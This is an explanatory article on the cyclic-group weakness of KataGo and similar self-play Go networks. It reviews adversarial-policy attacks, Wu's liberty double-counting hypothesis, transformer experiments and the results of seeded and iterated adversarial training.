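The team also changed the search. In normal self-play, a program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is the same program. The adversary instead drew its opponent's replies from KataGo's policy output. If KataGo was going to leave a threat unanswered, the search could follow that line through to the capture.

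An adversary that starts as a random network loses practically every game against KataGo, which makes it hard for the adversary to learn how to win. KataGo's training method helps because it also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from its losses.

The team also raised the difficulty in 28 stages. In the first 11, the adversary played successively later KataGo networks without search, starting with a very early one. In the other 17, it played the last of these networks with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. The adversary moved on when it was winning more than half of its games, or more than three-quarters in the later stages.

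Its strategy changed considerably along the way:

| Training steps | How the adversary played |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Beat the weakest network, with no consistent pattern |
| About 220 million | Captured large groups with few liberties, usually not rings |
| About 270 million | Mostly attacked rings, but struggled against search |
| Nearly 500 million | Set up captures further ahead and began to beat KataGo with search |
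| 545 million | Reached the version behind the headline results |

The adversary played about 1.01 million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. Its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's, mainly because the later victims searched so much. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

This is good evidence for the exploration view. KataGo missed the attack in 56.6 million games against itself, while a much smaller network found it in about a million games against KataGo. This kind of training could find the weakness when it was aimed at exploiting KataGo.

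The search for a weakness still depended on luck and on the starting point. Tseng and colleagues note that the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, instead exploited the team's own rule against early passing, which sometimes forced KataGo to play a harmful move.

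An adversary that started from the weights of the KataGo network it was attacking did not learn to beat it. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that training depends heavily on its starting point. The result is also consistent with the shared mistake, because a copy of KataGo has no reason to attack a ring it rates as safe. But this was a single run, and it might have succeeded with more training.

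At least one self-play program besides KataGo has weaknesses of this general kind. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

### How the weakness develops during self-play

If self-play eventually explored rings, a program should become less vulnerable as it trains. Tseng and colleagues checked this by training two programs from scratch through self-play, one using a transformer and the other a small convolutional network. They tested saved versions of each against two cyclic adversaries.

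In both programs, the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking. More training made them stronger at normal Go but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. Part of this increase may have little to do with rings, because early versions play less like the KataGo networks that the adversary had trained against and so may disrupt its attack by accident.

These runs were also short. The transformer program used 563 GPU-days, while the KataGo network attacked in 2022 used more than 21,000, according to Tseng and colleagues. That network is a better test of whether long training is enough, and it was still vulnerable.

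The transformer run is also weak evidence about the source of the error. The team twice replaced the network with a larger one, which started with random weights and trained first on the smaller network's games. The vulnerability fell at each switch, then rose quickly before the new network had played any games of its own, so training on the old games was enough to pass on the error. This is consistent with the training data causing the error, but it would also happen if these networks tended to learn the wrong rule from almost any collection of Go games.

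### Evidence from solved games

It is easier to check what self-play misses in games with a known solution. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. The researchers compared the programs' moves with those of an exact solver, both in self-play games and in positions that they reached by playing random moves:

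| Game | Correct moves in self-play | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% (14 of 35) |

All three programs did worse on positions unlike those in their usual games, as one would expect if they lacked training on such positions. But the samples are small, and the random positions may have been harder.

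The researchers then used the solver's answers as extra training. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the resulting program played all 60 test games perfectly but found a correct move in only 29 of 35 random positions. Evidently, a program can play perfectly in the positions it normally reaches and still make mistakes elsewhere. The results were reversed on the 9×10 board, with 94.8% correct in full games and a perfect score in the random positions, so the pattern isn't consistent.

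### Whether more varied games would help

KataGo already varies its training games a great deal. If a lack of variety caused the error, one might expect this to have helped. Defenders of the exploration view can answer that none of the variety made attacks on rings common. But that answer makes the view hard to test, because they can always say that the variety was of the wrong kind.

Recent research offers more deliberate ways to choose starting positions. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half of its games after zero to eight random moves. Most of the others start from a position in an earlier game where the search found several plausible moves, and the program then tries one it didn't play before. It also favours positions where the search substantially corrected the network's estimate.

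Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart games from positions that the program misjudged. They measure the misjudgment by the regret of a position at move t:

R = (1 / (T − t)) × Σ (Vᵢ − z)²

Here Vᵢ is the search's estimate for the move chosen at move i, z is the final result, and the sum runs from move t to the end of the game at move T. The method raised a strong 9×9 Go program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Neither ordinary AlphaZero training nor restarting from randomly chosen earlier positions brought any improvement.

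Regret alone would probably not uncover the error about rings. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the program gives the ring's owner a 99% chance of winning. If the ring survives and its owner wins, the squared error is 0.01² = 0.0001, so the method treats the position as well understood. If the opponent captures the ring and wins, the error is 0.99² ≈ 0.98, and the method would return to the position repeatedly. It could therefore make very good use of an accidental capture, but only after one has happened. Favoring estimates that the search has corrected, as the chess program does, has the same limitation, since KataGo's search often misses the danger too.

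Neither method has been tested against a cyclic adversary. The 9×9 board is also a poor place to test for this weakness, because the known adversaries don't win with rings on boards that small.

### Why strong players were expected to be safe

A game is transitive if its players fit into a single ranking, so that anyone who beats a stronger player also beats the weaker ones. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Self-play works best in transitive games, where a program that beats its previous version has also improved against everyone else.

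Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that real games become more transitive as players improve. They compare a game to a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the number of circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the best possible play. They report this shape in nine games.

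*JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It also describes a cycle of wins among saved versions of a single AlphaZero-style program, so the players that self-play produces can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest.

In this picture, KataGo should be close to the narrow tip and hardly ever lose to a player that amateurs can beat. The cyclic adversary is a clear exception, but it doesn't refute the general pattern, because that pattern depends on which players are sampled. Most players try to play well against everyone, so a normal sample is unlikely to include one that specialises in a single opponent's mistake.

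The tip of the top is a Nash equilibrium. KataGo's losses to the adversary show that it is far from this point, but some idealised forms of self-play provably reach it. In one, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. KataGo's training only adjusts its current moves towards those found by a limited search, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The adversary is much closer to a best response to KataGo than any opponent KataGo faced in self-play.

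### Training against many opponents

If the problem is a lack of different opponents, training against a population of them might solve it. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest policy-space response oracles, a method that keeps a collection of strategies, trains a new one to beat a mixture of them, adds it to the collection and repeats. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of many opponents. Both groups also mention the method that DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses to approximate an equilibrium directly.

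Nobody appears to have tested these methods on cyclic groups. The closest test is by Tseng and colleagues, who trained a victim and an adversary against each other in repeated rounds. New adversaries could still beat the final victim. But each round added only one new adversary, which started from the previous one, so the opponents may have been too similar to one another.

Another problem is the amount of computing required. If every new opponent needed as much as the original cyclic adversary, training seven would take about as much as training KataGo itself. A population would also help only if one of its members discovered an attack on rings, and judging by the adversary that started as a copy of KataGo, strong but similar players might not.

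Even if the test succeeded, shared mistakes and limited exploration could explain why KataGo keeps rating endangered rings as safe, but not why its network misjudges rings in the first place when it handles so many other unfamiliar positions well.

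## The view that the network cannot generalise from few examples

KataGo's network judges most new positions well because the methods it has learned also work on them. The third explanation is that its method of judging groups works on nearly every shape but fails on rings, and that the network sees too few rings to learn a better one.

Wu proposed the most detailed version, a hypothesis, in early 2023. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, and that in a ring the totals keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties more than once. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

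### How a ring could be miscounted

The KataGo networks of that time were convolutional, so information could move only one point across the board in each layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Each layer also had to learn separately how to pass the information on, because the layers didn't share weights. KataGo also had layers that summarised the whole board, but a summary doesn't show which stones are linked.

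Wu gives the example of a stone in the middle of a row. It receives a total of three liberties from the east, adds its own one liberty to the north, and passes four to the west. Totals also pass from west to east, and each stone can combine the two.

To see why this fails on a ring, it is enough to follow the totals in one direction. If stone i has lᵢ liberties of its own, the total it passes on at step t is

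mᵢ(t) = lᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t − 1)

In a row, the first stone receives nothing, so the total that reaches the last stone stops growing once it includes every liberty. A ring has no first stone, so its totals keep growing. In a ring of n stones with L liberties, every stone holds the correct total, L, after n steps, but 2L after 2n steps and 3L after 3n.

Here is the result for 24 stones with five liberties:

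| Steps | Total at the end of a row | Total in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 5 |
| 48 | 5 | 10 |
| 72 | 5 | 15 |

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers, so it had room for 72 steps. Suppose the ring has five liberties and is in a capturing race against a group with eight. The ring loses, but a network that counts its liberties as 10 or 15 would predict an easy win and no need to defend.

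To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each one came from, or which stones a total had already passed through. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity.

Small rings are easier because a few layers can cover the whole ring around a one-point eye. The network also has to recognise small rings to determine whether a group has two eyes.

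KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis. Its input marks the groups that have one, two or three liberties, according to Wu's 2020 paper on its training. But many capturing races begin with more liberties than that, and then the network has to count them itself. The marks may also partly explain why KataGo's estimate often collapses just before the capture, when the ring has very few liberties left.

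### Why training would leave the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings in danger appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. If so, the simple method is almost always good enough. Wu thinks a convolutional network would learn it first and then fail to learn the better method, which would help too rarely to justify the extra resources it needs.

The network would gain little in training from learning to judge these rings correctly, as a rough calculation shows. The penalty for each estimate is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual result. If it gives the ring's owner a 99% chance of winning and the owner loses, the penalty is −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6. Suppose this happens in 0.02% of training positions, which is what one game in 1,000 would produce if the ring were on the board for a fifth of the game. Judging all of these positions perfectly would lower the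 average penalty by 0.0002 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0009. Lowering the penalty by just 0.01 in a tenth of all positions would reduce the average slightly more, by 0.001.

This calculation assumes that the opponent always captures the ring. In self-play the opponent often misses the chance, so the network gains even less from judging rings correctly.

The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the view that self-play explores too little. Another participant in the discussion with Wu illustrates this with a hypothetical network that can't recognise rings in general. If an adversary kept trapping it in the top left corner, the network could learn that rings there are dangerous, but the adversary could then move to another corner. The network's design would make it hard to learn that rings are dangerous everywhere, and the training games would never force it to learn more than the local lesson.

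### Breaking the ring

The person who started that discussion doubted that Wu's theory was a complete explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

Wu's edited positions also support this, because cutting the ring restores KataGo's accurate evaluation even when the stones inside stay surrounded. It makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inside group.

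Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with four pairs of positions, making the smallest change they could:

| Source of the position | Change | State of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Swap the colours of the marked stones | Dead |
| A human's game against KataGo | Swap the colour of one stone | Dead |
| Based on an adversary's game | Move one stone by one point | Alive |
| From the same game | Move one stone by one point | Already broken in both versions |

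In the first two pairs, the same groups live or die in both versions, with the same number of liberties. The best moves are also the same, and the score differs by at most one point. Even so, many KataGo networks evaluate the two versions very differently.

These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network miscounts liberties. Most large rings in ordinary games may well be alive, so the network could have learned a cruder rule that large rings survive, which would produce the same results.

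Changing the number of liberties would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the network counts each of a ring's liberties twice, it should treat a ring with two liberties as having four, and still predict that the ring will lose to a group with eight. If it has learned that rings survive, it should rate the ring as safe regardless of the number of liberties. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

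### What the layers show

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces, between the two versions in each pair. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The activations looked fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board.

The same channels stood out in all three pairs with an intact ring, though more faintly when the ring was alive. They did not stand out in the fourth pair, where the ring was already broken, so they don't react to just any moved stone. They had also changed in a later KataGo network trained on cyclic positions.

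Wang and colleagues compared the attacked network with eight others from before and after it. The network with the most training on cyclic positions began to differ gradually after layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. They therefore say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, even though it seems to affect them most.

The channels may carry the network's overall estimate of who is winning rather than a count of anything. A liberty count would probably differ mainly at the stones of the ring, but these channels differ everywhere on the board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. In the first two pairs, breaking the ring changes the network's estimate a lot. In the third it should matter less, because the ring is alive anyway.

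A direct test would be to change the channels and check whether KataGo's judgment changes too. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies Leela Chess Zero in this way, using activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from one position into its processing of another. The same method could copy the activity of the layer 26 channels from a position with a broken ring into the version with the ring intact. If KataGo then rated the ring as dead, the error would at least pass through those channels.

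Chess research also suggests another way the error could arise. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes positions in which the middle layers of Leela's network find the right move but the final output doesn't choose it. The cause was a learned preference for safe play, and weakening it restored the right answer in most of these positions. KataGo's network might similarly detect a dying ring but override that result in later layers, in which case its counting would not be the problem.

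There seems to be no comparable work on how Go networks count liberties. Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's network, mentioned in the discussion with Wu that one group had looked at a related problem but hadn't got very far. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* calls the liberties of large circular groups a particularly interesting question for such research. A commenter on that article suggests starting with eyes, because the network only needs to count up to two.

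### A network without convolutions

Convolution plays a large role in Wu's hypothesis, so a natural test is to replace it. Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer instead, which divides the board into 2×2 patches and lets each patch combine information from all the others within a single layer. Wu had said beforehand that such a network could do better or worse on rings.

The transformer had 16 layers and learned only from its own self-play. The team estimated that its rating with 32,768 visits was 3863, just below 3877, the highest any human had reached. With twice as many visits, it beat the professional Yilun Yang by 12 points.

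The transformer still misjudged cyclic groups. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that visit count.

*Vision transformer* describes a game in which even capturing the inside group didn't save the transformer's ring. The transformer completed the ring at move 248 and captured the group inside at move 255. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new inside group. By move 283 the ring was lost, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

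One objection is that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring that covers much of the board. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards. But the adversary still won often on 13×13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built a position by hand on an 11×11 board that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. They doubt that a few more layers would help but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

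The team trained a small convolutional network for comparison. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so the team suggests that transformers may be "marginally more robust" than convolutional networks of equal strength.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could make the same mistake. Its patches can exchange information over any distance, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group. If it does this by following the links step by step, it could also double count around a ring. The transformer also used the same input features as KataGo, so ruling out convolution does not leave self-play as the only thing it could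 have had in common with the earlier programs.

KataGo's own switch to transformers should eventually allow a test on much stronger networks.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more encouraging result for ResTNet, the network with added transformer layers that also did better on ladders. It and the purely convolutional network had ten blocks each. On the 24 cyclic positions, the results were:

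| Network | Error in judging the rings | Games lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.44% |
| ResTNet | 1.07 | 23.91% |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted owner of the stones and the actual one, where 1 means Black and −1 means White. A completely wrong prediction scores (1 − (−1))² = 4, while always predicting 0, which favours neither player, would score 1. ResTNet's average is therefore no better than always predicting 0, though it probably comes from a mixture of good and bad predictions. If every prediction were either completely right or completely wrong, ResTNet would be wrong about 27% of the time and the convolutional network about 65%.

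ResTNet faced an easier test than the vision transformer because nobody retrained the adversary to beat it. The vision transformer also did well against the original adversary and lost heavily only after the adversary was retrained. But ResTNet's games started with the ring already on the board, so the two networks' percentages can't be compared directly.

The convolutional network's result is more informative about the cause of the error. Both networks learned from games between strong amateurs, with no self-play. Those players presumably didn't share KataGo's blind spot, so they would usually have attacked or defended a ring that was in danger. The convolutional network still misjudged most of the rings. This suggests that a network can acquire the error from ordinary games in which rings are rare, even if both players understand rings. Self-play could still make the error harder to correct.

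However, the researchers didn't repeat the test with the rings broken, so a ten-block network might be bad at judging any large group in danger.

Together, the two experiments weaken the part of Wu's hypothesis that attributes the failure to convolution. The results fit well with the broader idea that networks learn a shortcut that works on common shapes but fails on rings. It is still unknown whether the shortcut is a faulty liberty count.

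### Why people judge rings correctly

People also rarely see large rings in danger, yet they handle them easily. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". They also think that anyone who knows how to beat one version of the cyclic attack could almost certainly beat every version. KataGo, however, kept losing to new versions after retraining.

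Rarity alone can't explain the error, because KataGo's self-play games probably contain far more of these rings than the handful a person might meet in a lifetime of play. Even if only one game in 100,000 had a ring, the 56.6 million games generated to train the attacked network would include about 566 with one.

One reply is that people count liberties explicitly. They learn the rule of capture in their first lesson, and it applies to every shape. To count the liberties of a ring, a person goes round it once and stops at the starting point. An ordinary program can do the same by marking each liberty as it counts it. KataGo contains code like this to apply the rules, but its network can't use that code while evaluating a position and has to learn its own method from examples.

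This reply explains well why people need so few examples, and it supports the view that KataGo's problem is its method. Rare examples are enough for a learner that already has a general rule, but not for one whose shortcut fails on those examples.

But explicit counting may not be people's only protection. Strong players judge most groups at a glance and count only when a race looks close. A player may notice that a ring has no eyes and is surrounded by enemy stones long before counting.

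The evidence about people is also fairly informal, consisting mostly of expert judgment and games in which the adversary lost to amateurs. A better test would show amateurs the pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues used, with only a second or two to judge each one. If they did well without time to count, explicit counting couldn't be the main reason people judge rings correctly.

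## What happened when cyclic groups were made more common in training

KataGo's developers have added cyclic groups to its training games since December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later used a much higher proportion of them. Both efforts stopped the attacks that the network had trained against, but newly trained adversaries still beat it, usually with a slightly different cyclic group. This suggests that rarity in training is not the only reason KataGo misjudges these groups.

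### KataGo's seeded games

At first, 0.08% of self-play games started with a cyclic attack already under way. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Nobody tells the network who should win these games, so it has to learn that from the results.

Assuming a steady pace, KataGo played roughly 25 million games between December 2022 and the spring of 2024. Seeding 0.08% of them would give about 20,000 seeded games, and seeding 0.3% would give about 75,000.

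The seeding worked well against the original adversary, which had won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary lost all 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits. When the network played without any search, the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

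The comparison isn't exact, because the 2022 network had 40 blocks and the later one had 60. But the later network used much less search, which should have made it easier to beat. The adversary's win rate also fell steadily over a series of 60-block networks once the seeding began, so the larger size can't be the main reason the later network was harder to beat.

KataGo needed several hundred million training steps before the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply. In February 2024 the developers added positions from a newer cyclic attack, and this time KataGo improved faster. Perhaps the network had already learned something general about rings, but by then the developers had also raised the seeded share, and KataGo had moved to a new network design.

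### New attacks on the seeded networks

Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary further against networks that had learned from seeded games. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40.

The adversary was still capturing rings, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner. The new location probably doesn't fully explain this, because a convolutional network processes every part of the board in the same way. A ring on the side has more open board around it than one in a corner, so the fight to surround it would also be different.

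Tseng and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days against KataGo networks, switching to newer ones as the project released them. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

This adversary almost always built the same inside group, with a pattern the team calls a double cut (a cut is a move that separates enemy stones). The team suspects that seeding had closed off some other versions of the attack, leaving the adversary to rely on a narrower one. *Positional adversarial training* describes one of its wins at 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely surrounded the inside group by move 98, and the double cut was complete at move 122. KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 210 by connecting it to other stones, but it didn't, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217.

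After KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training data, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. The team then trained another adversary, whose rings were larger and more oblong. It won 75% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

In one of those games, KataGo's move 198 closed the ring and lost the game. The adversary had already connected some of its surrounding stones, giving them so many liberties that KataGo couldn't easily capture them to break out. The team thinks this may also hide the danger, because the search has to look further ahead to find the ring's capture in time to prevent it.

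| KataGo network | Time since seeding began | Adversary's extra training | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Before seeding | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 12 months | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

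Each row has a different adversary, and the last two networks share a design that the first two lack, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that seeding made KataGo worse. The drop in computing used to train the adversaries is also misleading, because the last two both started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. They could already attack rings and only had to adapt. Including the training it inherited, the last adversary used about 9% as much computing as the KataGo network it beat.

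The large-ring attack also won 35% of its games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically to beat that network. So the weakness was there before the developers added the new positions in February 2024.

Pelrine reproduced both later attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. More than 20 attempts at the double-cut attack failed before one worked at 512 visits. The large-ring attack worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

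The first of these wins suggests that KataGo had learned part of the lesson. The ring had a "tail" of extra stones, and Pelrine threatened to cut it off while also filling one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, so KataGo played elsewhere and let Pelrine capture the tail. It was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but on its next turn it played elsewhere again and lost the ring. Pelrine's earlier attempts had failed because KataGo responded to the danger in time, so the attack worked only when the decisive threat looked like an ordinary profitable capture.

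### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeded games are still self-play, so KataGo may never finish the attack a game starts with. Tseng and colleagues avoided this problem by having the network play against the adversary. This method needs more games than using hand-made positions, but no one has to design the positions.

They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network to resist the current adversary until its win rate levelled off, then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it.

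During training, 18% of the network's games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself. In the adversary games it learned only from its own moves, while in self-play it learned from both sides, so the adversary games supplied 0.18 / (0.18 + 2 × 0.82) ≈ 10% of its training samples. The team chose this mix after early tests in which the network quickly learned to resist the adversary without losing much general strength.

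With each defence, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because all the old games stayed in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly.

The network also relied partly on search to beat the adversary. Throughout the ninth round, it beat the latest adversary about 97% of the time at 300 visits, but at 8 visits its win rate started at 49% and reached only 74%.

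The team then tested the network against the ninth adversary, which it had never trained against. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine new adversaries attacked rings, but the inside group changed considerably:

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | The new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
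| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large inside group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | A ring, with no further details |
| 4–6 | 58 | 2,361 | Small inside group on the edge of the adversary's territory |
| 7–8 | 52 | 799 | Inside group with one to three kos |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Small diamond inside a square ring |

In most rounds the adversary placed the inside group early and let the network take the area around it. In rounds 4 to 6 the adversary took territory first. The network then invaded that territory and separated the inside group from the rest, forming the ring. The kos in rounds 7 and 8 make the race harder to judge, since a player may have to win a ko before filling a liberty.

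The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A new attack took 568 GPU-days on average, so another hundred would take about 57,000, more than the estimated 41,511 GPU-days used to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

The adversaries also progressed unevenly. In rounds 5, 6 and 8 they never got past opponents with 32 visits, so the next defence had only a weak attack to learn from. These adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies rather than met a network that was harder to beat, because the ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions of the network, even at 4,096 visits.

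The experiment had some success, because an attacker that starts without the intermediate networks may find it hard to beat the final network when that network searches deeply. The team trained two more adversaries against the final network without letting them practise on the intermediate ones. One used the bamboo-joint attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, though the original adversary also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly succeeded.

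The extra training seems to have weakened the network in normal play. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended network when both used 4,096 visits. The team had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training settings, including handicap games and varied komi, so the games against adversaries may not be the only cause.

### How many kinds of cyclic fight there are

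Wu thinks added examples will always leave gaps because rings can appear in a huge number of different fights. In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains that even ordinary capturing races vary enormously. The result depends on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share any, and whether any take an extra move to fill safely. A race may also involve a ko, and sometimes three or four groups at once.

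Eyes complicate the count further. A three-point eye takes three moves to fill, but a five-point eye takes eight, because the defender can capture the stones inside and the attacker has to start again. A group with a big eye usually beats one with a small eye, but there are exceptions too.

The number of cases grows quickly. For a rough count, suppose a ring can be small, medium or large, with no eye, a small eye or a big one. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled, the ring's links can be solid or loose, and there may or may not be a ko. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. If the ring and the group it is racing can each have one to eight liberties, the total is 108 × 64 = 6,912.

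Some of these combinations are impossible, and lessons from one should help with similar ones. Still, even if spread evenly, 20,000 to 75,000 seeded games would provide only about three to eleven games per combination. In practice they are spread unevenly, because they come from positions that players happened to find or an adversary used.

An adversary can win with only one kind of fight that KataGo gets wrong, and once it does, training puts little pressure on it to find others. The particular shape each adversary used may therefore mean very little. The double cut, for example, might be one of many weaknesses in the December 2023 network.

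KataGo has had similar trouble on the 9×9 board. Wu spent a few months training a network specially for that board, using a wide variety of positions, many of which KataGo had previously misjudged. The network improved a lot, but many of its evaluations still looked doubtful. Cyclic groups are probably not unusual in this respect. Adding misjudged positions to the training tends to correct the evaluations of those positions and others close to them.

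### Quantity, variety and generalisation

The network may have failed because it still had too few examples of cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues think that much more training on cyclic positions could plausibly make attacking KataGo require too much computing. They found that an adversary needed more computing for each gain in win rate against a seeded network than against an unseeded one. KataGo also learned to resist each known attack that its developers added to the training.

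The nine-round experiment is evidence that the problem is not simply a shortage of examples, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Its 18% share is more than 200 times KataGo's initial 0.08%, but KataGo's training run is far longer, so the total amounts are much closer. At about 50 samples per game, KataGo's seeded games had produced between one and four million samples by the spring of 2024. The nine rounds produced roughly six million from games against adversaries. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a hundred times as many examples would work.

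A lack of variety fits the results better. The six million samples came from only nine adversaries, the original and the first eight new ones. Each new adversary started from the previous one and tended to repeat the same shape, so the training games contained relatively few kinds of fight. Tseng and colleagues name variety in training as one of two important gaps, and they suggest looking for ways to find new attacks with less computation.

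The experiment also helps separate two parts of the exploration view. The adversary didn't share the network's mistake about rings, so it attacked them, and the network lost games when it defended badly. Even after training against these attacks, the network still failed against the next version of the adversary. In self-play both sides share the mistake, which may explain why the error persists there, but it can't explain this failure. The remaining explanations are the limited range of fights and the network's ability to learn from them.

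Tseng and colleagues name generalisation as the other gap. People can usually apply what they learn from one attack to the next, but Wu says networks seem to learn more by brute force, becoming mostly correct once they have seen enough of the possible combinations.

Variety and generalisation are hard to separate, because a network that generalises better from each example needs less variety. A researcher could train several copies of a network on 3, 10, 30 and 100 kinds of cyclic fight, keeping the total number of games the same, and then test them all on kinds that none had seen. If the error fell quickly as the number of kinds grew, more varied training would probably be enough. If the error barely changed, the network would need a better way of learning. No one appears to have published such a test.

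The results so far show that KataGo needed more than exposure to some large cyclic groups under attack. Rarity is still part of the problem, because a small number of seeded games made a big difference.

### KataGo's weakness since 2024

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But Wu calls the underlying problem unsolved and expects the network to still fail when the ring is large enough and the position has the right combination of complications.

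No one appears to have published a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger, 28-block networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them because that would have meant updating their modified version of the software. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is therefore the latest direct measurement, and is more than two years old.

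KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Its release notes from August 2024 to May 2026 (the latest is *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) list no change to the seeding of cyclic positions. But they mostly cover the software, and the developers can change the starting positions without a new release.

A KataGo feature from October 2025 could help people study games with rings. If a user steps through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the feature stores that result. When the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the move from there too. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it doesn't correct errors in the network itself.

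The networks are also stronger. In March 2026 KataGo published a 28-block network that an outside contributor had trained with a new method, mostly on the project's public data. That data includes the seeded games, so the network has probably learned from them too.

KataGo followed this with transformer networks in the summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights at essentially the same speed. This is encouraging because attacks on rings are complicated fights, but the announcement doesn't mention rings. The earlier vision transformer is also a reason for caution, since it lost most of its games against an adversary trained to beat it.

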